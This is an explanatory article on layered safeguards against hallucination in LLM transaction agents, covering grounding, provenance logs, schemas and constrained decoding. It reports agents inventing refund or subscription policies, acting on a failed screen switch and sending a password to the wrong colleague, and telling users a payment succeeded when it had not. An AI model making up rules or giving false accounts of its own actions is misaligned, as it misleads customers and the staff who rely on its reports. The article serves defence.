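# Layered defence against language-model hallucination in agents that carry out high-stakes transactions

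## What a transaction agent gets wrong and how layers are meant to stop it

A transaction agent is a language model connected to tools that can pay, order, book or change accounts. Language models generate likely continuations of the text they receive, and some of these are fluent but false. This is usually called hallucination, which here means output presented as fact but unsupported by the records, the user's instruction or the real world. In a transaction agent, a hallucination can cause a payment to the wrong firm or to an account that does not exist. Layered defence places several imperfect safeguards between the model's output and the transaction, so that if one misses an error, another may catch it.

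Definitions of "hallucination" vary. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a payments trade article, reserves the word for errors such as a made-up citation or a wrong number, and uses "confabulation" for an answer that fills a gap in the system's information. According to the same article, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, defines hallucination more broadly as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as factual. The broader definition is more practical for payments because either kind of error can lead to a wrong payment. The errors discussed here occur without an attacker, unlike security problems such as an outsider tricking an agent with instructions hidden in an invoice.

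### How a request becomes a payment

Suppose an accounts clerk types "pay the Northfield Paper invoice". A program that surrounds the model gathers the instruction, the text of the invoice and a description of every available tool, and passes all of it to the model as text. The description of a tool includes its schema, a formal statement of the fields the tool expects, their types and the values they may take. The model then writes its continuation. If that continuation is a tool call, meaning a structured request to run a function with named arguments, the program reads it and runs the function. A correct call for the clerk's invoice might look like this (the details are invented):

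```
pay_supplier(
    supplier = "Northfield Paper",
    account  = "40718826",
    amount   = 18400.00,
    currency = "EUR",
    invoice  = "NP-2291"
)
```

Until the function runs, the call is only a proposed transaction. Once it runs, the payment system returns a result, such as a confirmation number or an error. The program adds the result to the model's input, and the model may then write another call or a message telling the clerk that the invoice is paid.

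Conventional payment software copies a supplier's account number from the supplier file, which is the system of record for that fact, meaning the database the company treats as authoritative. A language model generates the number the same way it generates all other text. It will often reproduce a number that appears in the invoice, but not always. When the number is missing, or appears far back in a long document, the model can write a plausible one instead. The resulting call has the same format as a correct one, so nobody can tell from the eight digits alone whether the model copied them or made them up.

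A false sentence in a chat answer does harm only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. That reader is a weak safeguard, but an agent that executes its own calls doesn't have even that. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination in agents, argues for studying agents separately because their false content turns directly into actions.

A hallucination can also become the basis for the agent's next action. In one reported case, an agent had to message two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about invalid passwords in separate private chats. It wrote to Mike, then tried to open the chat with Mark, but the click failed and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent proceeded as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. If the messages had contained bank details for payments, the same error would have sent one supplier's money to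 another.

### What can be false

Zhang and colleagues sort hallucinated actions by the part of the agent's input they contradict: the task instructions, the history of the agent's earlier actions, or its observations of the environment, such as the contents of a web page or a file. That scheme is good for diagnosing a model, but for building safeguards it seems more useful to ask which fact in the transaction is false, because that determines which source the fact would have to be checked against. Five kinds of error cover most of what can go wrong with a payment or an order.

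The simplest error is an invented identifier or amount, such as an account number, order code or price that appears in no record. Checking it against the supplier file or invoice will reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to click a button numbered 339 when the real label was a339, possibly because most other labels on the page were plain numbers. They left such errors out of their test because other models handled them easily and the triggers were too ambiguous to test systematically. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a payments department would most want to know about wrong characters in identifiers.

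An agent can also pick a real but wrong record. For example, an agent asked to pay Northfield Paper might find Northfield Packaging in the supplier file and draft a payment to that firm. The name and account number are real and belong together, but the supplier is not the one on the invoice. Checking that the account exists, or that it belongs to the supplier named in the payment, will not catch the error.

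Agents also invent rules and permissions. PYMNTS recounts two well-known cases. Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died, and it told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such retroactive policy and refused the claim. It then argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, told a developer that each subscription now covered a single device, a policy the bot had made up. The story spread on Hacker News and Reddit before a correction from Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, reached users.

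PYMNTS reads the Moffatt ruling as establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems state on their behalf. A ruling from a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province is weak support for so broad a claim, and Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, says it is still unclear who is liable when a shopping agent makes a rogue purchase. Both bots only produced text. An agent with authority to issue refunds could have applied the imaginary bereavement policy to every customer who asked, and the airline would have found out from the refunds in its accounts.

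A misread instruction is harder to identify, because it depends partly on what the user meant but didn't say. The agent may drop a condition the user stated, or act on a wish the user never expressed. Zhang and colleagues classify the second error as a hallucination, under unfaithfulness to the task instructions. Failing to ask the user a question is a different fault, though it can lead to the same wrong purchase.

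Last, the agent can be wrong about what it has done. It may tell the clerk that an invoice is paid when the bank has rejected the payment, or overlook a payment that went through and make it again. MIRAGE-Bench describes agents that assumed an earlier step had succeeded and agents that repeated steps they had already completed. The bank ledger shows what actually happened. Checking the original proposal cannot find the error, since the proposal may have been correct.

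Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones, and attribute other wrong actions to missing domain knowledge, bad planning, or a history too long for the model to take in. The Northfield mix-up is a borderline case. It could be called hallucination, because the agent asserts a match that the records contradict, or carelessness. Either error can leave a supplier waiting for its money, so a safeguard should stop both.

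### How often it happens

No one has published the share of payments that agents get wrong through hallucination. The available measurements come from tests, each of which measures something slightly different.

MIRAGE-Bench, now dated, drew on agents' failures in six existing benchmarks to select situations that tended to provoke hallucination, including unreachable goals, questions outside the agent's knowledge, and screens that had not changed as expected. It froze each situation just before the critical step and prompted a model with the whole text for the next action. A second model judged whether that action was faithful, hallucinated or incomplete. Among the models that completed the whole test, between 29% and 44% of next actions were hallucinated. The range was 41% to 65% when the goal was unreachable, for example when a form lacked the field the user wanted filled in. Pop-up advertisements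 rarely caused hallucinations.

These rates don't measure how often agents err in everyday work, because the researchers chose decision points where agents tend to fail. The judge was also fallible, agreeing with human annotators on about 76% of a sample of 160. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues single out, in which an agent makes up information it needs but lacks, is probably less dated. In one case, a colleague asked the agent which department had organised a meeting. The agent's input didn't contain the answer, but one model replied that it was Engineering, while another asked its user. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on open-ended conversation encourages such made-up answers, which fits the wider finding that training rewards a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance.

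In November 2026 Visa (2026) published the first results of its Agentic Commerce Benchmark, which tested 22 models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping scenarios, with three attempts at each. Roberts explains that the customer was also an AI agent, which volunteered some of its needs but mentioned others only if the shopping agent asked. For example, a customer looking for a television might not volunteer that it had to work with a child's games console and come with a 30-day return window. To pass, the shopping agent had to uncover every requirement and decide correctly whether to buy, which meant buying nothing if nothing suitable was on sale.

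The models failed 42.8% of runs. The best passed 82.2% of its attempts and the worst 28.9%. Models often failed scenarios they had already passed, and all three attempts succeeded in only 34.2% of cases. The most important result for the design of safeguards is that 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. Some of those purchases may have been suitable by luck, because Visa failed any run in which the agent had not uncovered all the requirements, whatever it bought. But in each of them the agent went ahead without having met the conditions for a purchase.

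Visa sells products for this kind of commerce, so it has an interest in showing both that agents are promising and that they need help, though nothing in the test's design looks biased. The larger limitation is that the test covers only finding a product and deciding whether to buy it. Visa plans to extend it to checkout and payment later. The test counts missed requirements and bad decisions, so the 42.8% mostly measures misread or incomplete instructions. It does not measure how often agents invent information, so it is not comparable with the MIRAGE-Bench figures.

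*EComAgentBench* (2026), another shopping test, points to the same weakness. The average accuracy of seven models fell from 51.8% on requests with at most one unstated requirement to 27.2% on requests with three or more. Adding stated requirements did not cause a similar drop. Almost every model opened the customer's profile, which contained information that could fill the gaps, but then failed to use it. A safeguard that works by supplying records therefore does not ensure that the agent acts on them.

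### A worked example

None of these tests gives an error rate for supplier payments, so the figures in the example used from here on are invented. A company's transaction agent makes 10,000 supplier payments a month, and the proposal is wrong for 200 of them (2%). In 120 of these, the agent has invented the account number. In the other 80, it has picked a real but wrong supplier, such as Northfield Packaging instead of Northfield Paper. A typical invoice is for €18,400.

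If every wrong proposal were of that size and nothing stopped any of them, €3.68 million a month would go to the wrong destination. The actual loss would be smaller, because a bank will return a payment to an account that does not exist, and an honest supplier may send back money it was not owed. The safeguards still have to protect the full amount. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out invented rules, misread instructions and false reports. Of the two kinds of error it includes, an invented account number can be exposed by looking it up, whereas everything in the Northfield Packaging payment is real.

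### Defence in depth and the six layers

Defence in depth means relying on several barriers, none of them perfect. It began as a military term, and engineers in nuclear power and computer security adopted it. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, introduced its best-known illustration in 1990. He likened an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Each slice has holes, which are its weaknesses, and the holes shift and change size over time. A hazard that passes through a hole in one slice is usually stopped by the next. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

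Reason also distinguished active failures, the unsafe acts directly linked to an accident, from latent failures, which can lie dormant for months beforehand. A standard example from hospitals is a pair of drugs stored in similar packaging on the same shelf. The storage is the latent failure, and the nurse who gives the wrong drug commits the active one. Similarly, a supplier file with two Northfields is a latent failure, and the agent's choice of the wrong one is the active failure. A company that looked only at the agent would leave the cause in place.

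Safety researchers have argued that people apply the Swiss cheese model too widely and with too little else to support it. Its main shortcoming here is that it is a picture without numbers and does not predict how often the holes will line up.

The *Multi-Layered Framework for LLM Hallucination Mitigation in High-Stakes Applications* (2025), a tutorial that draws on experience in financial technology, has three layers of safeguards: control of what goes into the model, generation from retrieved evidence, and verification of the response. A supervisory agent passes a case to a person or another model when confidence falls too low. The tutorial starts from the premise that individual techniques have matured faster than the ability to combine them, and that teams often decide ad hoc when to retrieve evidence and when to escalate. All three layers deal with a response, but a payment needs a finer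 division because what can be done before it executes differs from what can be done afterwards.

A layer, then, is one safeguard in the stack, and it can do its work by preventing an error, by detecting it, or by recovering from it, which limits the cost. A proposal in the example meets six, in this order:

1. Grounding (prevents). The agent works from retrieved records instead of the model's memory. A provenance check, which is a piece of ordinary code, then confirms that each value in the proposal came from a record or from the user.
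2. Schemas, limits and account checks (prevent). The payment tool accepts only calls of the right form and below a set amount, and software compares the payee's name with the holder of the account.
3. A verifier (detects). A model or program reviews the proposal and accepts or rejects it before execution.
4. Expressed uncertainty and abstention (detect). When the evidence for a proposal is too weak, the agent declines to act or hands the case to a person.
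5. User confirmation (detects). The clerk sees the proposal and approves it or stops it.
6. Checks after the transaction (recover). The company compares its payments with its invoices and the bank ledger, and tries to get back what went astray.

The labels are approximate. A provenance check both detects errors and prevents payments, and a spending limit caps the damage from a wrong proposal but doesn't correct it. The labels still help show where a stack of defences is weak. For example, a company could install three good detectors and have no way to get money back.

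A layer's miss rate is the share of wrong proposals that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of correct proposals that it stops. Suppose that one layer catches all 120 invented account numbers and none of the 80 supplier mix-ups. It lets through 80 of 200 wrong proposals, a miss rate of 40%. If it also stops 49 of the 9,800 correct proposals, its false-block rate is 0.5%, and staff have to release those 49 payments by hand. The residual error rate is the share of all transactions that are wrong and pass every layer before execution. With no other layer in place, it would be 0.8%, or 80 of the month's 10,000 payments. Checks after the transaction cannot lower this rate, because the payment has already gone, but they can reduce the resulting loss.

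The layer catches every invented account number but never catches the wrong Northfield, so its average miss rate of 40% describes neither kind of error. A second layer that misses the same errors would only add delay. The usual way to estimate the combined miss rate of stacked safeguards is to multiply their individual miss rates, but this works only if the layers fail independently.

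## Grounding the agent in records and checking where each value came from

Grounding, the first of the six layers, has two parts. The system has to give the model the right facts before it drafts a payment, then check that the draft contains those facts and nothing the model made up. The check is needed even when retrieval works, because a model can ignore what it retrieves. The shopping agents in EComAgentBench mostly ignored the profiles they had opened.

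### Supplying the facts

An agent can get its facts from documents or from a database. For documents, the usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's request in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and pastes their text into the model's input. To query a database directly, the agent calls a tool such as `get_supplier("S-1042")`, and the system of record returns the supplier's name, account number and status as labelled fields.

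The agent should look up account numbers, prices and balances with a query by key, because they change and are stored under keys. Such a query returns the matching record or nothing, and if it returns nothing, ordinary code can halt the payment. Similarity search nearly always returns something, because some passage is always the closest. Text that has no key, such as a refund policy or a contract clause, still needs document retrieval. The agent also has to use the right key. If it searches the supplier file for "Northfield", it gets two records and has to choose one.

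Some fields should never come from the model's memory. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) classes an argument as "authority-bearing" if changing its value can change the recipient, the resource, or the authority under which the call runs. The paper is about attacks, but the definition also works for accidental errors. In a supplier payment, it covers the supplier, the account number and the invoice number. Amounts and currencies don't strictly fit the definition but need the same treatment. So does any policy that decides whether money is due. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, misstated the airline's rule on claiming bereavement fares retroactively.

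Newer models are not much more reliable when they answer from memory. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that do not exist. The rates ranged from 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, while the best rate in a comparable 2024 test was 3.59%. Package names are public, but a supplier's account number probably appears nowhere in a model's training data, so a model that writes one from memory is guessing.

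### How retrieval fails

The best-documented failures of retrieval come from legal research. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters released research tools built on RAG, and LexisNexis advertised their linked citations as "hallucination-free". In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to three of these tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support it.

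By that standard, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, on about 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 without a database. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, and when it answered directly it was not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. The tools date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards, so the rates are out of date. The kinds of failure are still instructive, because each has a counterpart in payments.

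When the requested record doesn't exist, a retrieval system may return a similar one instead. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it offered a real case that another judge had decided. It probably did so because the case repeats the word "judge" and its plaintiff was called William Luther. An agent asked to pay a firm that is not in the supplier file could likewise select a different firm with a similar name.

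Similar names can also lead a system to retrieve the wrong passage. When asked about the "equity clean-up" doctrine, Lexis+ AI described the "clean hands" doctrine, an unrelated rule, and cited a real case. An agent could confuse the two Northfields in the same way.

A record can be out of date. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a case that was still good law but that described *Casey*. A payment agent could make a similar error if a supplier changed banks last week and the agent reads a copy of the supplier file made last month. Querying the live file just before payment reduces this risk, provided that somebody has updated the file.

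Finally, the model can retrieve the right record but misread it. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. An agent makes the same kind of error if it opens the correct invoice but pays the subtotal instead of the total.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured one of these failures, inventing an answer when the real one is missing, on a much larger scale. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a vendor, but the method leaves little room for favourable grading. A program fills a database with made-up facts and then uses templates to write documents from it, so every question has a known answer. Some questions ask about entities that appear in no document, or about details that a document leaves out. Any specific answer about a nonexistent entity must be invented.

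With 32,000 tokens of documents (very roughly 24,000 English words), the best of 35 models invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other top-tier models did so for 5% to 7%. Rates nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, all eleven models still in the test exceeded 10%. Most models invented answers less often when the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, was set above zero. A temperature of zero, a common precaution against invention, still gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases.

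Reading documents well did not stop a model from inventing answers either. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports an earlier run of the same test, in which DeepSeek-V3 answered 88.3% of single-document questions correctly at 128,000 tokens but invented answers to 30.4% of the questions that had none. Roig tested only open-weight models, so the best commercial models may do better. The trend with context length is still a reason to prefer direct queries, because a query returns a few labelled fields, while a retrieval system may paste in whole documents.

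### The provenance check

Even a model with the right record in front of it can write the wrong value. A provenance check deals with this by keeping a log of every value that a tool has returned or the user has typed. It then rejects any proposal that contains an identifier or amount not in the log:

```
on user message:   log each identifier and amount in it
on tool result:    log each field, with its record and the time

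on proposal:
    for each argument that needs a source:
        value = argument in standard format
        if value is not in the log under a permitted source:
            reject the proposal and name the argument
    otherwise pass the proposal to the next layer
```

The check uses no language model, so it gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a similar procedure for defending agents against attack. The procedure looks for an exact match for an argument's value in what the user typed, then in the tool results. If it finds none, it checks whether the value clearly derives from a known source. If the origin of an authority-bearing argument is still ambiguous, the procedure gives it a low-trust label. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) labels every argument of a call with its source and removes the labels before the tool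 runs.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a working provenance check outside payments. The agents can finish certain tasks only by submitting a report. A validator accepts a number in the report only under set conditions, such as when the number appears in the tool output that the report cites. The validator also compares each cited output with a stored fingerprint of the original, so an agent cannot cite an output that has since changed.

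The log must exclude the model's own messages, or the algorithm could accept an invented number because the model had written it earlier. Error messages can cause the same problem less obviously. If the agent looks up an invented account number and the tool returns "no supplier holds account 40718862", the invented number now appears in a tool result. The log should therefore take values only from the fields of records that a query found, and never from text that repeats what the agent sent.

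The log also has to be complete. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied models that judge whether an argument in a tool call is correct. In practice, such judges often see a shortened history. In one car-rental task from a benchmark they used, the correct vehicle number appeared 2,946 characters into a search result that the system had cut at 1,000, and every judge shown in that example rejected the number. On that benchmark, seven judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the source had been cut than when the value was visible. Ordinary code that searched a shortened log would do worse, because it would reject every correct value whose source had been cut.

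Correct values can fail to match for other reasons. The invoice may have "€18,400.00" where the proposal has 18400, so the check must convert both to one format. A currency may come from a default in the tool's schema that nobody mentioned, so the log should include defaults. Computed values are harder to match. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, give the example of a user who owes two months' rent at $850 a month. The correct payment is $1,700, but that figure does not appear in any source.

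The ProvenanceGuard system asks a language model whether each value follows from the evidence, and exempts text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. It can therefore accept the $1,700, but its check is less certain than an exact match. In a test on office tasks, with results averaged over eleven models, it let through 18.7% of the runs that contained a wrong action, compared with 32.4% for a single prompt asking a model to judge the action. It also intervened in 13.0% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful, compared with 31.2% for the single prompt. For payments, it seems safer to have a calculator tool do the sum, because the result is then logged like any other tool output.

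Finding a value somewhere in the log is weak evidence if the log doesn't record what the value represented. The number 18400 might be a quantity of envelopes rather than an amount of money. Ma and colleagues gave judges the parts of the history surrounding each occurrence of a proposed value. Of 59 wrong values that appeared in the history, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49. If the log keeps field names, a check can require an account number to come from the account field of the supplier file and an amount to come from the total on the invoice.

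Someone has to write these requirements down for each tool. In a trial on 150 arguments from six outside connectors, the automatic classification in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. For a payment tool with five arguments, a person can write the requirements in minutes.

### Matching values to documents

Invoices often arrive as scans or PDFs, without labelled fields. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the check for such documents, as part of a design called HALO. It looks for the exact value in the document, then for a close match in case the formatting differs. It also looks for the value next to an expected label such as "Total Due:", which helps confirm that the number is the total. Finally, it checks the fields against each other. The line items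 should add up to the subtotal, and the invoice date should precede the due date.

HALO combines such signals into a score. In a worked example, an exact match counts for 0.30, a match beside the label for 0.40, and a valid format and a plausible size for 0.15 each. A correctly extracted total of €1,234.56 scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, only the format and size checks pass, the score falls to 0.30, and the document goes to a person. Close matching suits names and dates but is dangerous for identifiers, because an account number with one wrong digit would still match closely but could belong to a different account.

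Răduță and colleagues work for FlowX.AI, which sells this kind of system. They describe their case study of an insurer as illustrative, but they also tested a simplified version of the check on 2,700 model responses in which human annotators had marked the hallucinations. The results don't support their conclusion that the check is strong where the source is a structured record. It caught 95% of the hallucinated responses there, but their published rates imply that it also flagged roughly nine in ten of the correct ones. The rates also imply that about 64% of those responses contained a hallucination, so flagging every response would have scored slightly better on their main measure. Across the whole test, exact matching alone did almost as well as the full method.

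The test is a poor guide to payments and could make checking them look either harder or easier than it is. The test responses were whole passages of prose, whereas a payment has a few separate fields, and it is much simpler to check whether an eight-digit number appears in a document. But if the software that reads the scan gets a digit wrong, the check will compare the proposal with the misread text and find a match.

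### Routing risky requests past the model

A system can also keep the model from writing the risky value at all. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses whether a new power plant or a large consumer can safely connect to an electricity grid. Only a simulation can find the limit at a given point. Asked for the limit at one point on a test grid, the model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 megawatts without running the simulation, when the verified limit was 3.9 megawatts.

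In Grid-Mind, ordinary code now inspects each request before the model sees it. If the user wants a maximum capacity, the code asks for any missing details and then runs the simulation itself. For other requests, a scanner adds a warning if the finished answer contains figures such as "50 MW" but the agent called no analysis tool in that turn. This check is much weaker than a log of values, because a single simulation is enough to prevent the warning, even if the model invented some of the numbers in the answer.

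There is little evidence that routing prevents errors. Shamseldein put eight capacity questions to each of two models with the routing and the scanner switched off, and both models still ran the simulation every time. With the safeguards on, DeepSeek-R1's average response time did fall from 94 seconds to 28. Routing can easily be applied to payments. When a clerk's request contains an invoice number, code can look up and fill in the invoice, supplier and account. Requests that the code fails to recognise still go to the model, so the provenance check is still needed.

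### Both errors in the worked example

The clerk asks the agent to pay the Northfield Paper invoice. The agent reads the invoice and looks up the supplier, so the log now holds the invoice number NP-2291, the total of €18,400 and the account number 40718826. The agent then drafts a payment to 40718862, which the check rejects because that number is not in the log. If the log is sound, the check also rejects the rest of the month's 120 invented account numbers, which together put €2,208,000 at risk. It also raises the 49 false alarms assumed earlier, most of them probably due to an unusual format or a computed amount.

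Suppose the agent searches the supplier file for "Northfield", opens the record for the wrong supplier, Northfield Packaging, and drafts a payment from it. The check passes the payment because every value has a proper source. The name and account number are in the log and came from the system of record, and the amount and invoice number came from the invoice. The check passes all 80 supplier mix-ups in the same way. LexisNexis's linked citations had the same limitation, since a link led to a real case even if the answer misdescribed it.

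A stricter rule could require the payee's name to match the name on the invoice. But firms often invoice under a trading name that differs from the one in the supplier file, so an exact match would stop many correct payments, and a match loose enough to allow them might well accept Northfield Packaging too. A tax number on both the invoice and the supplier record would show whether the payee is the right supplier. ProvenanceGuard has a stage that checks, without access to the proposal, whether the evidence supports more than one action. It might stop the payment if the clerk had typed only "pay Northfield". But when the invoice names Northfield Paper, the evidence supports only one action, so that stage would not stop the payment. The example assumes that the company has no shared tax number to check, so 80 wrong payments, worth €1,472,000, go on to the next layer.

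## Restricting what the agent can submit with schemas, limits and account checks

The second layer, made up of schemas, limits and account checks, narrows the range of payments that the agent can request.

### How constrained decoding works

A developer can put a schema in the model's input and hope that the model follows it. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. Here is a schema for the supplier payment, written in JSON Schema, the usual language for describing structured data:

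```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier_id": {"enum": ["S-1042", "S-1077", "unknown"]},
    "invoice":     {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "amount":      {"type": "number"},
    "currency":    {"enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "USD"]}
  },
  "required": ["supplier_id", "invoice", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An "enum" is a closed list of permitted values. S-1042 is Northfield Paper and S-1077 is Northfield Packaging. A real supplier file may have thousands of entries, so code can fill the enum with only the records that the agent's search returned. The schema deliberately omits the account number. The payment tool looks it up from the supplier's ID, so the model cannot submit an invented one.

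A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running it picks one. Constrained decoding changes this procedure as follows:

1. Before the model starts, software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what. Outlines, an open-source tool that *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes, builds a finite state machine, which keeps track of how far the output has got and what it may contain next.
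2. At each step, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows. After `"currency": "`, it allows only tokens that lead to EUR, GBP or USD.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again. An allowed token with probability P now has probability P/Z.
5. The program picks a token, and the cycle repeats until the call is complete.

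Suppose the model is about to write the currency as a single token, with probabilities of 60% for EUR, 30% for "euros", 5% for GBP, 3% for USD and 2% for "€". The grammar allows only EUR, GBP and USD, so their total probability, Z, is 0.68. Dividing each of their probabilities by Z gives 88.2% for EUR, 7.4% for GBP and 4.4% for USD.

### What the schema guarantees

Without enforcement, compliance depends on the model and the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on almost 10,000 schemas from real software. Without enforcement, the model produced compliant output for 90% of one set of function-call schemas but only 13% of the hardest set from GitHub. With Guidance, the best open-source enforcement tool overall, those figures rose to 96% and 41%. A larger model would do better without enforcement.

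The tools also differed in which rules they enforced. On an official test suite with 45 categories of schema feature, XGrammar let through some invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. A developer can therefore write a rule into a schema and wrongly assume the software applies it.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) states that in strict mode the model's output will match the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* makes a similar promise for Claude models, except that a refusal or an answer cut off at the length limit may not match, and a value from a closed list may come back with different capitalization.

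Anthropic's system also cannot enforce a minimum or maximum on a number. Most of its helper libraries move such a limit into the field's description, where the model sees it only as text, and some then check the finished answer. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* handles small whole numbers by listing the permitted values, as in a flight search that allows 1 to 10 passengers. There are too many possible payment amounts to list, so code has to enforce any cap on payments.

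Even perfect enforcement guarantees only the form of a call. The schema above accepts a call that names S-1077, invoice NP-2291 and 18,400 euros, even though the correct call names S-1042. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example from a calendar tool, in which the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model produced a valid request for a 180-minute one.

Constrained decoding can make this kind of error more common. In the currency example, the unconstrained model wrote a wrong currency 8% of the time and output that the payment tool would reject 32% of the time. With the constraint, it wrote nothing that the tool would reject, but it wrote a wrong currency 11.8% of the time. Benchmarks usually count a malformed answer as a failure, so the constraint improves the score. In a payment system, however, a malformed call is fairly harmless because the tool rejects it and no money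 moves.

Ray measured this on three small models. The constraint raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but it also raised the share that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. On the calendar task, one model with 1.5 billion parameters always produced valid calls, even without the constraint, but adding it cut the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the new errors were wrong durations. Few companies would let a model this small make payments, but the result shows why counting valid calls is a poor way to measure safety.

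### Whether the constraint makes answers worse

Researchers have disagreed about how strict output formats affect model performance since *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which found that they tended to hurt performance on reasoning tasks but could help on classification. Geng and colleagues then found small gains on three reasoning tasks when output was constrained, including a rise in accuracy from 80.1% to as much as 83.8% on school mathematics.

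Studies also disagree about whether any loss comes from asking for JSON in the prompt or from blocking tokens. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately on six open-weight models and attributed an average loss of 3.9 points to the request and 1.6 to the blocking. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that blocking caused most of the loss on competition mathematics, where the request lowered scores by at most 5.2 points. The newest measurements, in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), also point to blocking, which lowered scores by 1.2 points on one model, 4.4 on another and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The request made little difference and slightly helped two of the three models.

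*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that restricting a model's output to a grammar does no harm if the grammar permits the correct answer. At each step, the probability of the correct token is divided by the total probability of all the tokens the grammar permits. That total is at most 1, so the probability of the whole correct answer can only stay the same or rise. The paper's experiments on open-weight models agree, provided that the constrained and unconstrained versions use the same prompt and target the same format.

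The proof is sound, but it assumes that the model's reasoning is already written and that a correct answer in the wrong format is a failure. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the second assumption matters. A model is about to answer "89,000", which a person would accept, but the grammar forbids the comma and the model writes 890000 instead. In a payment, this error would multiply the amount by ten, although the provenance check would then reject an amount that appears in no record.

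These results suggest letting the model reason freely and applying the grammar only to the final call. Lee and colleagues found that separating reasoning from formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy, and that three newer commercial models lost almost nothing when they wrote JSON. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and logic puzzles. Copying four fields from an invoice involves much less reasoning, so the loss is probably small for a payment agent running on a strong model. The 25-point drop on one ordinary model is still reason enough to test the model the company uses.

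The effect of constrained decoding on speed depends on the software. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on school mathematics. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Guidance was more than twice as fast per token as the unconstrained model, because when the grammar allows only one continuation, Guidance inserts it without running the model.

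### Required fields and the "unknown" value

A schema can cause a hallucination if it requires a fact that the agent doesn't have. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed models a social-media post with a count of replies but not their text, and asked how people had reacted. When GPT-5.5 answered in ordinary prose, it made up a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in a required field for the sentiment of the replies, it made one up in all 40 trials. Ten of the thirteen models made up a reaction every time the field was required. Usman also instructed six models not to infer sentiment, which made no difference to four of them.

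The type of field also mattered. When a support call had no transcript, GPT-5.5 still made up a mood from a required closed list in 20 of 20 trials. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field was free text and it could write "no quote available". Closed lists are therefore riskier, and a provenance check has difficulty catching invented values in them because every permitted value is already in the schema.

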